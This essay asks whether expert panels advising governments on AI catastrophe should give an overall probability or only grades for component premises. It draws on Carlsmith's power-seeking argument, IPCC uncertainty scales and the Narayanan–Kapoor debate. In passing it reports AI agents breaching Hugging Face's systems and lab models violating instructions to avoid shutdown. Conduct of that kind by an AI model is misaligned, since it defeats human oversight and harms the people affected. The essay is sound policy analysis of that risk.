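# Whether policymakers need an overall verdict on AI catastrophe or only ratings of its component claims

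## What component ratings and overall judgements are

Experts who assess the risk of a catastrophe from artificial intelligence (AI) can report to governments in two ways. They can give an overall judgement of the conclusion, for example that there is a 2% chance of such a catastrophe this century. Or they can give component ratings, which grade the claims that the argument for that conclusion depends on but not the conclusion itself. Researchers disagree about which kind of report serves policymakers better. Nuclear engineers and climate scientists faced the same choice decades before AI researchers did.

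Suppose a minister asks a scientific panel how likely an AI catastrophe is. The panel sends back six claims, each with an expert grade, but no figure for the catastrophe itself. One claim concerns whether very capable systems will arrive in the next few decades, and another concerns how hard it will be to make them pursue the goals their developers intend. The minister may well think the panel has not answered the question, though the panel may think it has graded the claims it could. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026), a news explainer on worst-case scenarios, takes up the minister's question and says that no one can accurately guess the odds.

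A component claim is one of the separate claims that must be true for an argument's conclusion to follow. A component rating is an expert's grade of one such claim, given as a probability, a standard word for a range of probabilities, or a level of confidence. An overall probability is an overall judgement expressed as a number.

### The six premises

The minister's six claims come from Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, a report written at the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy. Its subject is existential catastrophe, meaning the destruction of humanity's long-term potential, and it considers the period up to 2070. The systems in question have three properties. They outperform the best humans at tasks that bring power, such as scientific research, military strategy or persuasion; they make plans and carry them out; and they understand the world well enough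 to foresee what they would gain by acquiring power over people. In plain words, the premises are these:

1. Timelines: it will become possible and affordable to build such systems.
2. Incentives: there will be strong reasons to build and deploy them.
3. Alignment difficulty: it will be much harder to build systems that would never seek power in unintended ways than to build systems that sometimes would, but that look attractive enough to deploy anyway.
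4. High-impact failures: some deployed systems will seek power in unintended ways and do enormous damage, on the order of a trillion dollars or more.
5. Disempowerment: some of this power-seeking will grow until practically all of humanity has permanently lost power.
6. Catastrophe: that loss will amount to an existential catastrophe.

Each premise after the first assumes that the earlier ones are true, so a probability for premise 5 is conditional. It is the probability that the problem will grow into the disempowerment of humanity if AI systems have already sought power and done damage on that scale. A minister who sees the word "likely" beside premise 5 could easily misread it as a forecast that humanity will probably lose power. An author can also state the premises as free-standing claims, and then a rating of premise 5 has to reflect all the doubts about premises 1 to 4. The two versions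 call for quite different ratings, even though their wording is almost the same.

Unlike the other premises, premise 6 requires a judgement of value as well as of fact, so no measurement could settle it. Carlsmith is concerned with disempowerment that AI systems impose on people who have lost control of them, and does not assume that humans keeping power is always good. A list of component ratings can therefore contain value judgements even without an overall conclusion.

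The list also covers only one route to disaster. A terrorist who used an AI system to design a pathogen could cause a catastrophe without any of the power-seeking in premises 3 to 5, and an answer built on the six premises would leave that possibility out. The route the list does cover can also be divided up differently. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) sorts the research by claims that correspond closely, but not exactly, to Carlsmith's. One of its separate claims is that some AI systems will know that they are AI systems and whether they are in training or in use. Choosing the components therefore requires expert judgement before any grading begins.

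Carlsmith gave each premise a rough probability and combined these into an overall one, but described the main aim as productive debate rather than a specific number. An assessor can use the same list to rate only the premises or to judge the conclusion as well.

### Two scales for grading a claim

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which assesses climate research for governments, has the most developed system for grading claims of this kind. *Guidance Note for Lead Authors of the IPCC Fifth Assessment Report* (Mastrandrea, Field and colleagues, 2010) gave the panel's authors two scales.

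One scale is for confidence. A chapter's writing team first rates the evidence for a finding as limited, medium or robust, based on its type, amount, quality and consistency. The team then rates how far the evidence and the experts agree, as low, medium or high. It uses the two ratings to choose one of five confidence levels: very low, low, medium, high or very high. Stronger evidence or greater agreement should generally raise the level, but there is no formula, so two teams could choose different levels for the same combination. The guidance requires a "traceable account" of the reasoning, so that readers can find out why a finding received its level. It also warns against treating confidence as a probability, so "high confidence" does not mean 80% or any other figure.

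The other scale is for likelihood, and it does stand for probabilities. Each likelihood term has a fixed range:

| Likelihood term | Probability of the outcome |
|---|---|
| Virtually certain | 99–100% |
| Very likely | 90–100% |
| Likely | 66–100% |
| About as likely as not | 33–66% |
| Unlikely | 0–33% |
| Very unlikely | 0–10% |
| Exceptionally unlikely | 0–1% |

The ranges overlap. "Likely" extends to 100%, so an outcome with a probability of 97% is both likely and very likely. The bottom of the table matters more for catastrophes, because "exceptionally unlikely" covers both a chance of one in 150 and one in a million, and few governments would treat those two risks alike. Mastrandrea and colleagues recognised the difficulty in general terms. They encouraged authors to report on improbable outcomes with severe effects, and to give a full probability range instead of a single term where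 the information allowed it. They also ruled out using "about as likely as not" to mean "we do not know".

Here is the third premise on each scale, in shortened form and with grades invented for the illustration:

- Confidence: "Advanced AI systems will be hard to align (medium confidence; robust evidence, medium agreement)."
- Likelihood: "It is likely that advanced AI systems will be hard to align."

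The confidence version shows the minister how well supported the claim is but gives no probability. The likelihood version gives a probability of at least 66% but doesn't show whether that figure comes from a large body of experiments or from a vote. If the panel had found only limited evidence and low agreement, then under the guidance it should have reported "limited evidence, low agreement" without a confidence level or likelihood term. That could well be the right result for some of the six premises.

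A die can illustrate the difference between likelihood and confidence. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University that studies security and emerging technology, asks readers to imagine that they have seen three faces of a die, one with a star and two blank. An observer might reasonably put the probability of rolling a star at one in three. Someone who had seen all six faces of another die and found two stars would give the same answer, but should be more confident in it because they would have far better evidence.

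IPCC reports often use the likelihood and confidence scales together. Dethier (2023), in *Interpreting the Probabilistic Language in IPCC Reports*, quotes the panel's 2013 finding that climate sensitivity, the eventual warming from a doubling of atmospheric carbon dioxide, is "likely in the range 1.5°C to 4.5°C with high confidence" and very unlikely to exceed 6°C, with medium confidence. Dethier reads the confidence level as applying to the whole probabilistic statement, so the panel has high confidence that "likely" is the right term for the range. Scholars still dispute what kind of probability the likelihood terms express, but an AI panel could copy the format unchanged: "It is likely that advanced AI systems will be hard to align (medium confidence)."

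Under the guidance, when one finding depends on another, authors should also evaluate and report the certainty of each separately, even if the certainty of the first is low. A climate author can therefore report high confidence that an ice sheet's collapse would have a certain effect, but little confidence that the ice sheet will collapse. Applying this rule to Carlsmith's argument produces the minister's page of six grades.

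### Three things a minister may mean by a verdict

People who complain that a panel has given "no verdict" can have three different things in mind.

Policymakers may want an overall probability, which is what the minister literally asked for. Or they may want a category, such as "dangerous" or "acceptable", which requires a threshold as well as an estimate. Two officials who both put the chance of catastrophe at 2% can disagree about whether that is dangerous without either being wrong about AI. Or policymakers may want a recommendation, such as to license large training runs or to leave the industry alone. A recommendation depends on an overall judgement, but also on what the measure would cost, how well it would work and how much weight the government gives to the people who gain and lose by it.

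An assessor can give any of the three without the others. Carlsmith, for example, gives an overall probability but explicitly leaves aside which measures might lower the risk.

Developers who write a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough to use, typically offer a category rather than a number. In *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025) examine one whose top claim is that deploying an AI system "does not pose unacceptable cyber risk". The two narrower claims supporting it are that the system would not make attackers more effective at conventional cyberattacks and that it creates no risk of new kinds of attack. Barrett and colleagues observe that a decision-maker who reads this still has to ask how confident to be that the top claim is true. They compare the situation to a forecast of a sunny day when past records show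 that such forecasts are wrong one time in twenty. The forecast and its reliability are separate pieces of information, even when the forecast is itself a probability. An assessor might put the risk of a catastrophe below one in a thousand but have only moderate confidence in the argument for that figure, so a minister who gets an overall probability may still have to ask how much confidence to place in it.

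The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026), a group of 40 experts that the UN General Assembly established, cannot make recommendations in its reports because its mandate is to be "policy-relevant but not policy-prescriptive". In September 2026 it issued a brief on an incident in which AI agents that OpenAI was evaluating breached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The panel's announcement, *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), names three conditions under which people could lose control of an AI system: the system has a goal its developers did not intend, it is capable enough to act on that goal, and its surroundings do not prevent it from doing so. The panel found all three in this incident. It did not predict a severe loss of control, but it added that uncertainty about this was not evidence that the systems would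 stay controllable. One member, Qinghua Lu, called for new safeguards in the announcement, which comes close to a recommendation, but did not give a probability. The panel's findings could therefore leave a minister fairly alarmed but without a probability to put in a briefing.

### The case for component ratings and three charges against them

Defenders of component ratings argue that experts should grade the claims they have evidence about. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI reports that AI systems in laboratory tests have violated safety instructions to avoid being shut down, which bears on alignment difficulty. Nobody has comparable observations of machines disempowering humanity. Separate grades distinguish the better-supported claims from the speculative ones and show where two experts disagree, whereas an overall probability hides these differences. *AI existential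 risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, a 2024 essay by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, argues that no comparable past events or reliable theory exist from which to derive an overall probability, and that forecasters who rely on personal judgement differ by orders of magnitude. A government that imposes burdens on people because of such a number owes them an explanation that it cannot give. CSET points out that policymakers are not restricted to asking for probabilities.

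Critics object, first, that rating only the premises is evasive. The minister asked about the catastrophe, and an expert who has studied all six premises presumably has some opinion about what they jointly imply. By withholding it, the expert escapes blame if it proves wrong. *Uncertainty* (2022), a chapter in a scholarly book about the IPCC, makes a related criticism of the panel's graded language, calling it an "alibi" that permits plausible hedging.

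Another objection to component ratings is that they leave the hardest step of the assessment to the people least equipped for it. If the panel does not combine its six grades into an overall view, ministers, their staff and the newspapers must. They would have to notice that the premises are conditional on one another. They would also have to interpret a mix of confidence levels and likelihood terms, which cannot be combined arithmetically because a confidence level is not a probability. Barrett and colleagues note that the executives who decide whether to deploy an AI system may have limited technical background, and the same is true of many ministers.

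The last objection to component ratings is that advocates can quote them selectively. A campaigner for strict regulation can accurately quote the panel's grades for incentives and alignment difficulty, while a company that opposes regulation can accurately quote its grade for disempowerment. *Uncertainty* describes a similar tactic in climate politics, where contrarians have used scientists' own statements about uncertainty to argue that governments should not act until knowledge is complete. Critics think an overall judgement would leave advocates less room for this, because anyone who wanted a different conclusion would have to contradict the panel openly.

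## Whether withholding an overall judgement is honest or evasive

A panel that grades six premises but gives no overall judgement may have no reliable judgement to give, or it may have one that it would rather not publish. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that nobody can reliably estimate the probability of human extinction from AI. Their essay, *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, starts from what a government owes the people it governs.

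### Narayanan and Kapoor's argument

A government that bans the open release of AI models restricts companies and researchers who may not share its fears. Narayanan and Kapoor hold that a liberal democracy should not limit freedom based on beliefs that reasonable people can reject, so a forecaster whose estimate is used to justify such a ban must be able to persuade a sceptic. A tipster who quotes odds on a horse race doesn't have to explain them, because anyone can ignore the tip. Narayanan and Kapoor consider three ways to justify a forecast: pointing to similar past events, deducing the probability from a theory, and relying on personal judgement.

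Insurers estimate a driver's risk from the accidents of comparable drivers, a group that statisticians call a reference class. The choice of data might change the estimate by 20% or so. Political events are harder to classify. A Greek exit from the eurozone could count as a failed negotiation, a withdrawal from an international agreement or a forced change of currency. For extinction caused by AI, forecasters have tried using the extinction of animal species, the Industrial Revolution and accidents that killed many people as reference classes. Narayanan and Kapoor think none of these provides any evidence about whether people can build a superintelligent system or keep control of it.

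Scientists can use theory to estimate the risk from asteroids. Astronomers have observed thousands of small impacts and can infer from them how often large ones should occur. Physicists use data from nuclear weapons tests to help calculate how large an impact would darken the skies long enough to ruin agriculture. AI risk depends on technical progress and on how governments act, and nobody has a comparable model of either. Some researchers have estimated how much computing power human-level AI would need by assuming it must match the brain, but even a correct estimate would not show whether people could control the result.

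That leaves personal judgement, which varies greatly between people. In a 2022 forecasting tournament, the higher estimates from AI experts were at least a hundred times the lower estimates from people with outstanding forecasting records.

Narayanan and Kapoor use a thought experiment to argue that a government can't rely on forecasters' track records to decide whose estimates of very small risks to trust. Two forecasters predict a long series of events whose true probabilities range evenly from 0 to 1, and both know every true probability. One always reports it exactly. The other does the same but never goes below 1%, and so overstates a one-in-a-million risk by a factor of 10,000. Their scores hardly differ, because only about one event in a hundred has a true probability below 1%. On those events, the second forecaster loses at most about 0.01 points on average under the logarithmic score,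 which is the logarithm of the probability a forecaster gave to what actually happened. The average gap across all events is therefore at most about 0.01 × 0.01, or 0.0001 points. Each forecaster would have to make something like a hundred million predictions before a gap that small stood out from chance variation, or nearer a trillion under the Brier score, which uses the squared distance between forecast and outcome.

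Under the logarithmic score, a forecaster who gives a probability of zero to something that then happens receives an infinite penalty, so anyone unsure between 0.01% and 1% has a reason to choose the higher figure. Narayanan and Kapoor also suspect that people who already worry about AI are more likely to take up forecasting it. They acknowledge that forecasters may also have reasons to underestimate the risk, but find these less persuasive and set them aside. They think the burden of proof falls on whoever wants to restrict other people's freedom, and advocates of restriction are currently the ones citing high estimates.

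Narayanan and Kapoor do see a use for forecasts of AI milestones, where forecasters can build a track record, but they are wary even of these. In 2024, forecasters on the platform Metaculus put the chance of "human-machine intelligence parity" before 2040 at 96%. Narayanan and Kapoor agreed with the figure, but the question defined parity by performance in graduate exams, which they considered a poor guide to AI's effects on the world. They would prefer forecasts of changes in the labour market or of military spending on AI.

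Their position has changed little since. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they call catastrophic misalignment a "speculative" risk, meaning that the true risk may be zero and that research could show whether it is. They compare it to the asteroid YR4, which in early 2025 had about a 2% chance of hitting the Earth in 2032 until further measurements resolved the question. They recommend research that would reduce the uncertainty about AI, and policies that help whether or not the danger is real. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* (2026), they added that restrictions based on anticipated harm need a stronger justification than restrictions based on harm that has already occurred. AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, a reply from a group of forecasters, objects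 to labelling a risk speculative and then giving it low priority. Narayanan still counts existential threats among the "valid things to worry about" and welcomes research on them in a 2026 interview, Persuasion's *Arvind Narayanan on Why AI Isn’t All That Revolutionary*.

### Whether the components are any better supported

Narayanan and Kapoor's argument that a government must be able to explain the basis of a policy can be used to defend component ratings, though they did not propose that a panel grade Carlsmith's six premises. With separate grades, a reader can trace the grade for alignment difficulty to laboratory tests and the grade for incentives to what companies spend and earn. An economist can check the incentives grade without knowing how to train a model. When AI agents breached Hugging Face's systems in 2026, a panel could have reconsidered its grade for alignment difficulty and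 left its grade for timelines unchanged. Someone who sees only an overall probability rise from 2% to 3% can't tell which underlying estimate has changed. *p(Doom) Is Stupid*, a 2026 Breakthrough Journal essay by two writers who have spent their careers disputing predictions of environmental catastrophe, also urges readers to examine the pathways to disaster and the assumptions behind the numbers.

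Component ratings also avoid part of the scoring problem. A chance of one in a million is almost impossible to check against a record, but an assessor may well give a premise a probability of 30% or 70%, and a few hundred forecasts in that range are enough to show whether the assessor habitually and seriously exaggerates. However, the later premises are conditional, so nobody can score a forecast of what will happen after AI systems have done a trillion dollars' worth of damage unless they do that damage.

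The same premises have the least evidence. Narayanan and Kapoor say the main uncertainty is whether anyone can develop superintelligent AI and whether people would lose control of it. Carlsmith's premises cover roughly the same questions, so dividing up the argument has not removed the uncertainty. Narayanan and Kapoor also read the explanations that forecasters gave in the 2022 tournament and found hardly any quantitative modelling, especially about how likely bad outcomes would be once powerful AI existed. A probability for disempowerment, given earlier failures, would rest on that kind of reasoning. If the lack of past cases and theory rules out giving a probability for the catastrophe, it also rules out giving one for disempowerment.

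The pseudonymous blogger titotal points out in *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain* that even for asteroids, scientists can reliably estimate how often one like the one that killed the dinosaurs hits the Earth, but not whether people would manage to deflect it. Separate grades would show a government which of the two estimates to trust, though the estimate for deflection would remain a guess.

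Carlsmith's fifth premise would probably receive only "limited evidence, low agreement" under the climate panel's rules. Component ratings therefore help the minister most with timelines and incentives and least with disempowerment, which the answer to the original question largely depends on.

### Hickman's reply

Molly Hickman, who worked at Metaculus, replied to Narayanan and Kapoor in *A Case for Nuanced Risk Assessment* (2024). Hickman argues that everyone makes claims about the future and that the alternative to a number is usually a vaguer claim. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves wrote that restricting AI development would probably increase existential risk, and Hickman asks by how much.

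Numbers also show how people would respond to new evidence. In Hickman's example, a sceptic puts the risk of an AI catastrophe at one in a million and a worried colleague puts it at 10%. The sceptic sees a 1% chance that an AI-assisted cyberattack will shut down the US power grid for a day, and the colleague sees an 80% chance. When such an attack happens, the sceptic raises the risk of catastrophe to one in a thousand, while the colleague raises it only to 10.2%, having already expected something similar. The sceptic's figures are inconsistent. A 1% chance of an event that would raise the risk to one in a thousand already implies a risk of at least one in 100,000, ten times the sceptic's starting figure. If anything, the mistake helps Hickman's case, because nobody could have detected it if the sceptic had said "remote" and then "low".

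Hickman's main historical example is the Russian invasion of Ukraine. Metaculus opened a question on it on 11 December 2021, and four days later forecasters put the chance at 34%. They raised it to 45% by 28 January and 70% by 11 February, and Russia invaded on 24 February. During those weeks *Foreign Policy* and *Al Jazeera* ran articles predicting that Russia would not invade. The forecasts were useful, but the question had an answer within three months, and wars between neighbouring states have many precedents. Narayanan and Kapoor accept forecasting of that sort but doubt that skill at it carries over to predicting extinction, just as they would not believe a successful election forecaster who announced that aliens were about to land.

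Hickman's partial answer is that people who keep being surprised by the pace of AI progress should lose some credibility when they call the technology hype, and people who keep getting it right have probably understood something. Such a track record is a reasonable way to choose whom to believe about timelines. It is a much weaker reason to believe anyone about disempowerment, since a person can predict next year's models accurately and still be wrong about what those models would do with power.

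On the choice between component ratings and an overall probability, Hickman is closer to Narayanan and Kapoor than the exchange suggests. Hickman thinks much of the value for policymakers lies in identifying the precursors of a catastrophe, and that the exact distribution of overall estimates matters less. In *Conditional Trees*, a working paper that the Forecasting Research Institute had released a few days earlier, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024), including Hickman, asked experts for networks of shorter-term questions whose answers would be informative about AI risk. But a question is informative in this sense only if its answer would change someone's view of the overall risk, so researchers who choose components this way need at least a rough overall judgement.

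Narayanan and Kapoor have overall judgements too. They strongly disagree with a public statement on AI risk from the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, but praise its bluntness. The statement called for preventing extinction from AI to be a global priority and gave no probability. They think numbers add little to such a message, because experts turn vague fears into figures and policymakers turn the figures back into vague fears. Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, described an estimate of 15% as techno-optimistic, but Narayanan and Kapoor would use that term only for a figure about a thousand times lower. Their argument therefore counts against giving an overall probability but does not show that experts should withhold an overall opinion.

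### The charge of evasion

Suppose most members of the minister's panel privately put the chance of catastrophe at about 5%, but the panel publishes only the six grades. None of the grades is false, but the minister might conclude that the panel sees little to worry about, since it would surely have warned him otherwise. A colleague reading the same grades might conclude that the panel is badly frightened and too cautious to admit it. The panel could have prevented both misreadings with one sentence giving its members' estimate. On this argument, omitting the estimate withholds information that the panel has and the minister asked for.

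*Communicating Uncertainty*, an essay in Issues in Science and Technology by Baruch Fischhoff, who studies risk communication, describes an October 2005 survey that asked public health experts and technology experts how likely avian flu was to begin spreading efficiently between people within three years. Most of the health experts said around 10%. The technology experts gave higher figures, and Fischhoff thinks they had probably noticed how concerned the health experts were and assumed that the probability must be high. But a 10% chance was enough to cause that concern, given how many of those infected were likely to die. Fischhoff says that experts who prefer words to numbers put "their preferences above decisionmakers' needs". The essay does not consider panels that leave out their overall conclusion, but they too make their audience guess what the experts think.

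Blessenohl and Sarikaya (2022), in *Science advice*, offer a principle that would support the charge of evasion. They compare three rules for advisers: say only what you are confident of, say whatever will lead to the best policy, or say what will make the policymaker's own probabilities as accurate as possible. Under the third, which they explore in most detail, an adviser who thinks a pollutant has a 70% chance of being toxic should say whatever brings the policymaker close to 70%. Accuracy matters most on the question being discussed, and the minister asked about catastrophe. Six accurate grades would not satisfy the rule if they left the minister believing 40% while the panel believed 5%. Blessenohl and Sarikaya acknowledge that the rule seems to permit a lie if it leaves the policymaker better informed. The rule also measures accuracy by the adviser's own beliefs. Narayanan and Kapoor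 would presumably object that moving a minister towards an expert's hunch is no improvement, because they regard experts' hunches on this subject as no more credible than anyone else's.

Critics can add that withholding a verdict has political effects. Where no law restricts AI development, companies will continue it unless someone makes a case for intervention, and a panel that draws no overall conclusion has not made that case. Narayanan and Kapoor's rule about the burden of proof openly gives this advantage to opponents of restrictions. But the effect depends on existing policy. If a country already required licences for large training runs, the panel's silence would help keep that requirement in place, and AI companies would be the ones to call the panel evasive.

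Defenders can reply that a panel may have no shared opinion to conceal. If ten of its members put the risk near zero and ten put it above 20%, the average describes nobody's view. A panel may also reasonably think that it should use its authority only for what its members know as experts. If a scientific panel guesses 5%, a minister will give the figure more weight than if a journalist had guessed it, and perhaps more than it deserves.

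These replies justify a panel in refusing to adopt a collective figure, but they do much less to justify saying nothing about the refusal, which leaves the minister with nothing to assess. The panel could report that its members disagree and by how much, or that most of them hold a view they consider poorly supported. Narayanan and Kapoor would still have forecasters publish, with a clear account of their evidence and method, so that policymakers can decide whether the justification is good enough. They cite the 2022 tournament as an example of such openness.

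### Whether component ratings avoid value judgements

Panels have another reason to rate only the components. Elected politicians should decide how much risk a country accepts, and a scientist who gives an overall verdict may seem to be deciding for them. Philosophers of science have argued for decades about whether an adviser can report findings without making such value judgements.

Rudner (1953), in *The Scientist qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments*, argued that scientists cannot avoid making value judgements. Evidence never completely proves a hypothesis, so scientists who accept or reject one have to decide when the evidence is strong enough. How strong it must be depends on how bad a mistake would be. People rightly demand more evidence that a drug contains no lethal dose of a poison than that a batch of belt buckles is free of defects. Rudner wondered how sure the Manhattan Project's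 scientists had wanted to be that the first atomic explosion would not set off an uncontrollable chain reaction, and whether they had consciously asked themselves that question.

Rudner argued that scientists still have to accept hypotheses even if they only report probabilities and let others decide what to accept. A scientist who reports that a hypothesis has a probability of 70% has accepted another hypothesis, that the probability is 70%, and must have decided that the evidence for it was good enough.

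Steele (2012), in *The Scientist qua Policy Advisor Makes Value Judgments*, agrees with critics that Rudner's argument was faulty but defends its conclusion. Steele broadens Rudner's assumption about the form in which scientists must communicate their results, and argues that advisers have to make value judgements for fundamental practical reasons. The climate panel's scale shows how the form of a report can matter. Suppose the evidence puts the chance that advanced AI systems will be hard to align between 60% and 70%. The boundary between "about as likely as not" and "likely" is 66%, so a panel could choose "likely" because it fears complacency, or "about as likely as not" because it fears needless regulation, without misreporting the evidence. The philosopher Wendy Parker considers a traditional challenge like Rudner's "tailor-made" for climate science.

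Betz (2013) argues in *In defence of the value free ideal* that advisers can avoid making moral judgements by making weaker claims. Scientists can give a range, say what follows from each of several assumptions, or report that an outcome is consistent with everything they know, rather than state that dioxins do or do not cause cancer. Betz's example of good practice is the climate panel's guidance, which Betz reads as telling authors who cannot agree on a probability to offer something less precise, and to say that a process is poorly understood if they can establish nothing more. The philosopher Heather Douglas had already objected that someone must still judge whether the description of the uncertainty is accurate enough, and that this too is a moral judgement. Betz replies that advisers can keep weakening a claim until it is as secure as the statement that plutonium is toxic, which no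 government hesitates to rely on.

This reply works, but component ratings of AI risk are useful to a government largely to the extent that they go beyond what Betz's standard allows. The claim "We cannot rule out that AI systems will disempower humanity" is about as secure as Betz requires, and few people would dispute it, but it would not help a minister choose between licensing the industry and ignoring it. "It is likely that advanced AI systems will be hard to align" would help with that choice, but nobody could defend it as confidently as the claim that plutonium is toxic, so Rudner's argument applies to it in full.

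Component ratings also involve value judgements. Carlsmith's last premise contains one, and the choice of premises may too. Someone must also judge whether the evidence for each of the six premises is good enough for a grade. Neither component ratings nor an overall probability requires the panel to decide how much risk a country should accept. The panel would make that decision for the minister only if it gave a recommendation or used a category such as "dangerous".

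The philosopher Kevin Elliott, whom Betz quotes, describes scientists as "passing the buck" when they withhold their judgement and leave decision-makers to accept or reject a hypothesis for themselves. Betz answers that a hedged claim differs from uninterpreted evidence because policymakers can learn from it how uncertain the science is and then apply their own attitude to risk. This is a good answer, but a panel can hedge its conclusion as easily as its premises. It could write, "We cannot put a probability on an AI catastrophe, and nothing we know rules one out." That is an overall judgement, although a weak one, and it explains why the panel gives no figure. It would be evasive only if the members held more definite views and had agreed to leave them out.

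## What rated claims imply about the conclusion

If a minister has grades for six premises but no overall verdict, an official can calculate one within a minute from some kinds of grade, but other kinds are compatible with almost any verdict.

### Multiplying conditional ratings

The easiest case is a set of probabilities in which each rating assumes that the earlier premises are true. For two claims, A and B, the rule is:

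P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B given A)

If A holds in 80 of 100 equally likely futures, and B holds in half of those 80, then both hold in 40. The same step extends to all six premises:

P(all six) = P(1) × P(2 given 1) × P(3 given 1 and 2) × … × P(6 given 1 to 5)

Mathematicians call this the chain rule. It does not require the premises to be independent, because each conditional rating already takes account of how that premise depends on the ones before it. Carlsmith gave the premises 65%, 80%, 40%, 65%, 40% and 95%, which multiply to about 5%. (Carlsmith later raised the overall figure to more than 10%.)

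Rating premises with likelihood terms instead of numbers makes the overall probability much vaguer. On the climate panel's scale, "likely" means 66% to 100%, so six premises that are each "likely", given the earlier ones, allow an overall probability anywhere from about 8% (0.66⁶) to 100%. If every premise is at 83%, the middle of the range, the overall probability is about 33%. An official who sees "likely" six times will probably expect the conclusion to be likely too, but each premise would need to be at about 93% for that. Six premises rated "very likely", which means at least 90%, guarantee only 53%.

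Carlsmith's own figures would lose precision in the same way. Four of them fall within "about as likely as not", one is "likely" and one is "very likely". An official who received only those terms could work out that the overall probability lies between 0.7% and 19%, but the upper bound is about 27 times the lower.

Multiplication also enlarges disagreements. An expert who puts every premise at 60% gets about 5% for the conclusion, while a colleague who puts every premise at 80% gets 26%, though their views might look fairly close on any single premise. The philosophers Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne give a starker example in *AI Survival Stories*. They consider four ways in which humanity might survive: scientific barriers stop AI from becoming extremely powerful, a ban does so, powerful systems have goals that don't lead them to destroy people, or people reliably detect and disable the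 dangerous ones. Humanity is destroyed only if all four fail. A pessimist who gives each way a 10% chance of working, if the earlier ones have failed, gets a 66% chance of destruction. An optimist who gives each a 90% chance gets one in 10,000. The pessimist's probability of failure is nine times the optimist's at each step and 6,561 times the optimist's overall.

The combined probability is only as accurate as the ratings behind it, and conditional ratings are hard to give. To rate disempowerment, an expert has to imagine a world where alignment proved difficult, developers deployed the systems anyway, and whatever warnings came first did not prevent enormous damage. An expert who keeps today's world in mind may well give too low a figure. Carlsmith acknowledges this problem, and also that the result may depend on how many premises the argument uses. People hesitate to go near 100%, so someone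 who would give a claim 95% might give 90% to each of three steps that make it up, and end with 73%. Carlsmith tries to counter this with a version that has fewer premises, but also points out that a forecaster who judges the conclusion directly may overlook how many things have to go wrong.

### Ratings that are not conditional

A panel may instead rate each premise as a free-standing claim. If two claims are each 70% likely, each fails in 30 of 100 equally likely futures. Both claims hold in 70 futures if they fail in the same 30, but in only 40 if they never fail together. The probability that both are true can therefore be anything from 40% to 70%, and it is 49% if the claims are independent.

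For any number of claims, the limits are:

- The joint probability cannot be higher than the lowest individual rating.
- It cannot be lower than 100% minus the sum of the doubts, where the doubt about a claim is 100% minus its rating. If the doubts add up to more than 100%, the lower limit is zero.

If six free-standing claims are each rated at 83%, each has a 17% chance of being false. Those chances add up to 102%, so the probability that all six are true could be anything from zero to 83%. If the claims were independent, it would again be 33%, but Carlsmith's premises are hardly independent, since damaging failures are more probable if alignment is difficult. The official could guess that the true figure is above 33% but could not tell how far above, because that depends on connections between the premises that the panel considered but did not report.

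Safety engineers use the second limit under the name "sum of doubts". Barrett and colleagues apply it to one small part of a safety case, the claim that people would detect a new type of AI-enabled cyberattack and take the AI system offline within seven days. The claim depends on seven components, some of which are statements of evidence and others assumptions that connect the steps. With illustrative ratings, the sum of doubts gives a lower limit of zero for confidence in the claim, and simple multiplication gives 20%. To be 95% confident in the claim, a developer would need about 99.3% confidence in every component, since the 5 percentage points of doubt are divided among seven components. Multiplication gives practically the same requirement, because when each doubt is that small, two components would rarely be false together.

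The sum of doubts is exact only when no two of the claims can be false at once. Barrett and colleagues incorrectly state that it is exact when the doubts are independent. The lower limit holds however the claims are related.

A developer making a safety case has to show that every component holds, so a long chain of claims counts against the developer. In Carlsmith's argument, a long chain counts against whoever predicts a catastrophe. Either side can make the other's conclusion look improbable by dividing it into more steps and asking for a separate rating of each.

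### Confidence levels and the weakest step

If the panel gave confidence levels, the official cannot multiply them, because they are only ranks. "Medium" is higher than "low", but by no defined amount. A panel could also have high confidence that disempowerment is unlikely, and an official who converted that into an 80% chance of disempowerment would reverse the panel's finding.

Climate scientists face this problem when they trace an effect back through several causes. In *Good Practice Guidance Paper on Detection and Attribution*, which came out of an IPCC expert meeting, Hegerl, Hoegh-Guldberg and colleagues (2010) recommend that authors assign a confidence level to each step and then assess the combined result. They expect the combined assessment to be "similar to or weaker than the weakest step".

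Hegerl and colleagues give an example about coral reefs that has two causal steps. First, rising carbon dioxide in the air makes seawater more acidic and reduces its carbonate ions. This follows from physics and chemistry, and field measurements agree. Second, the shortage of carbonate ions makes it harder for corals to build their skeletons. Experiments support this, but the results vary with the corals' genes and past living conditions. Researchers found a decline in skeleton-building across more than 300 coral colonies on the Great Barrier Reef, which fits both steps, but the sea had also been warming. Hegerl and colleagues conclude that the two steps together are more uncertain than either alone.

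When a conclusion depends on every claim in a chain, a strong claim can't make up for a weak one. If the ratings are unconditional probabilities, the conclusion can be no more probable than the lowest-rated claim. It can be much less probable, because moderate doubts accumulate. Six independent claims at 70% have a joint probability of about 12%, but rating the chain by its weakest link would give 70%, however many claims there were. The phrase "or weaker" in the climate guidance allows for this but doesn't specify how much weaker.

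The rule can also make a panel seem less sure than it is. A panel might have strong evidence that nobody could build the AI systems in Carlsmith's argument within five years, and almost no evidence about disempowerment. It would give the argument's weakest step very low confidence, but it could still be highly confident that this route would not lead to catastrophe within five years. A panel that can't assert the conclusion because one premise is poorly supported may still be able to deny it.

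### Majorities and medians

A panel has many members, and it has to turn their separate opinions into one grade for each premise. The official can then go wrong even if every grade is accurate. Suppose three experts vote on two claims, and accept that there will be a serious accident only if both are true:

| | Alignment is hard | Companies will rush deployment | Serious accident |
|---|---|---|---|
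| Expert 1 | Yes | No | No |
| Expert 2 | No | Yes | No |
| Expert 3 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Two of the three panel members accept each claim, but only one accepts both. If the panel publishes the votes on the claims, the official will infer that the panel expects a serious accident, even though most of its members do not.

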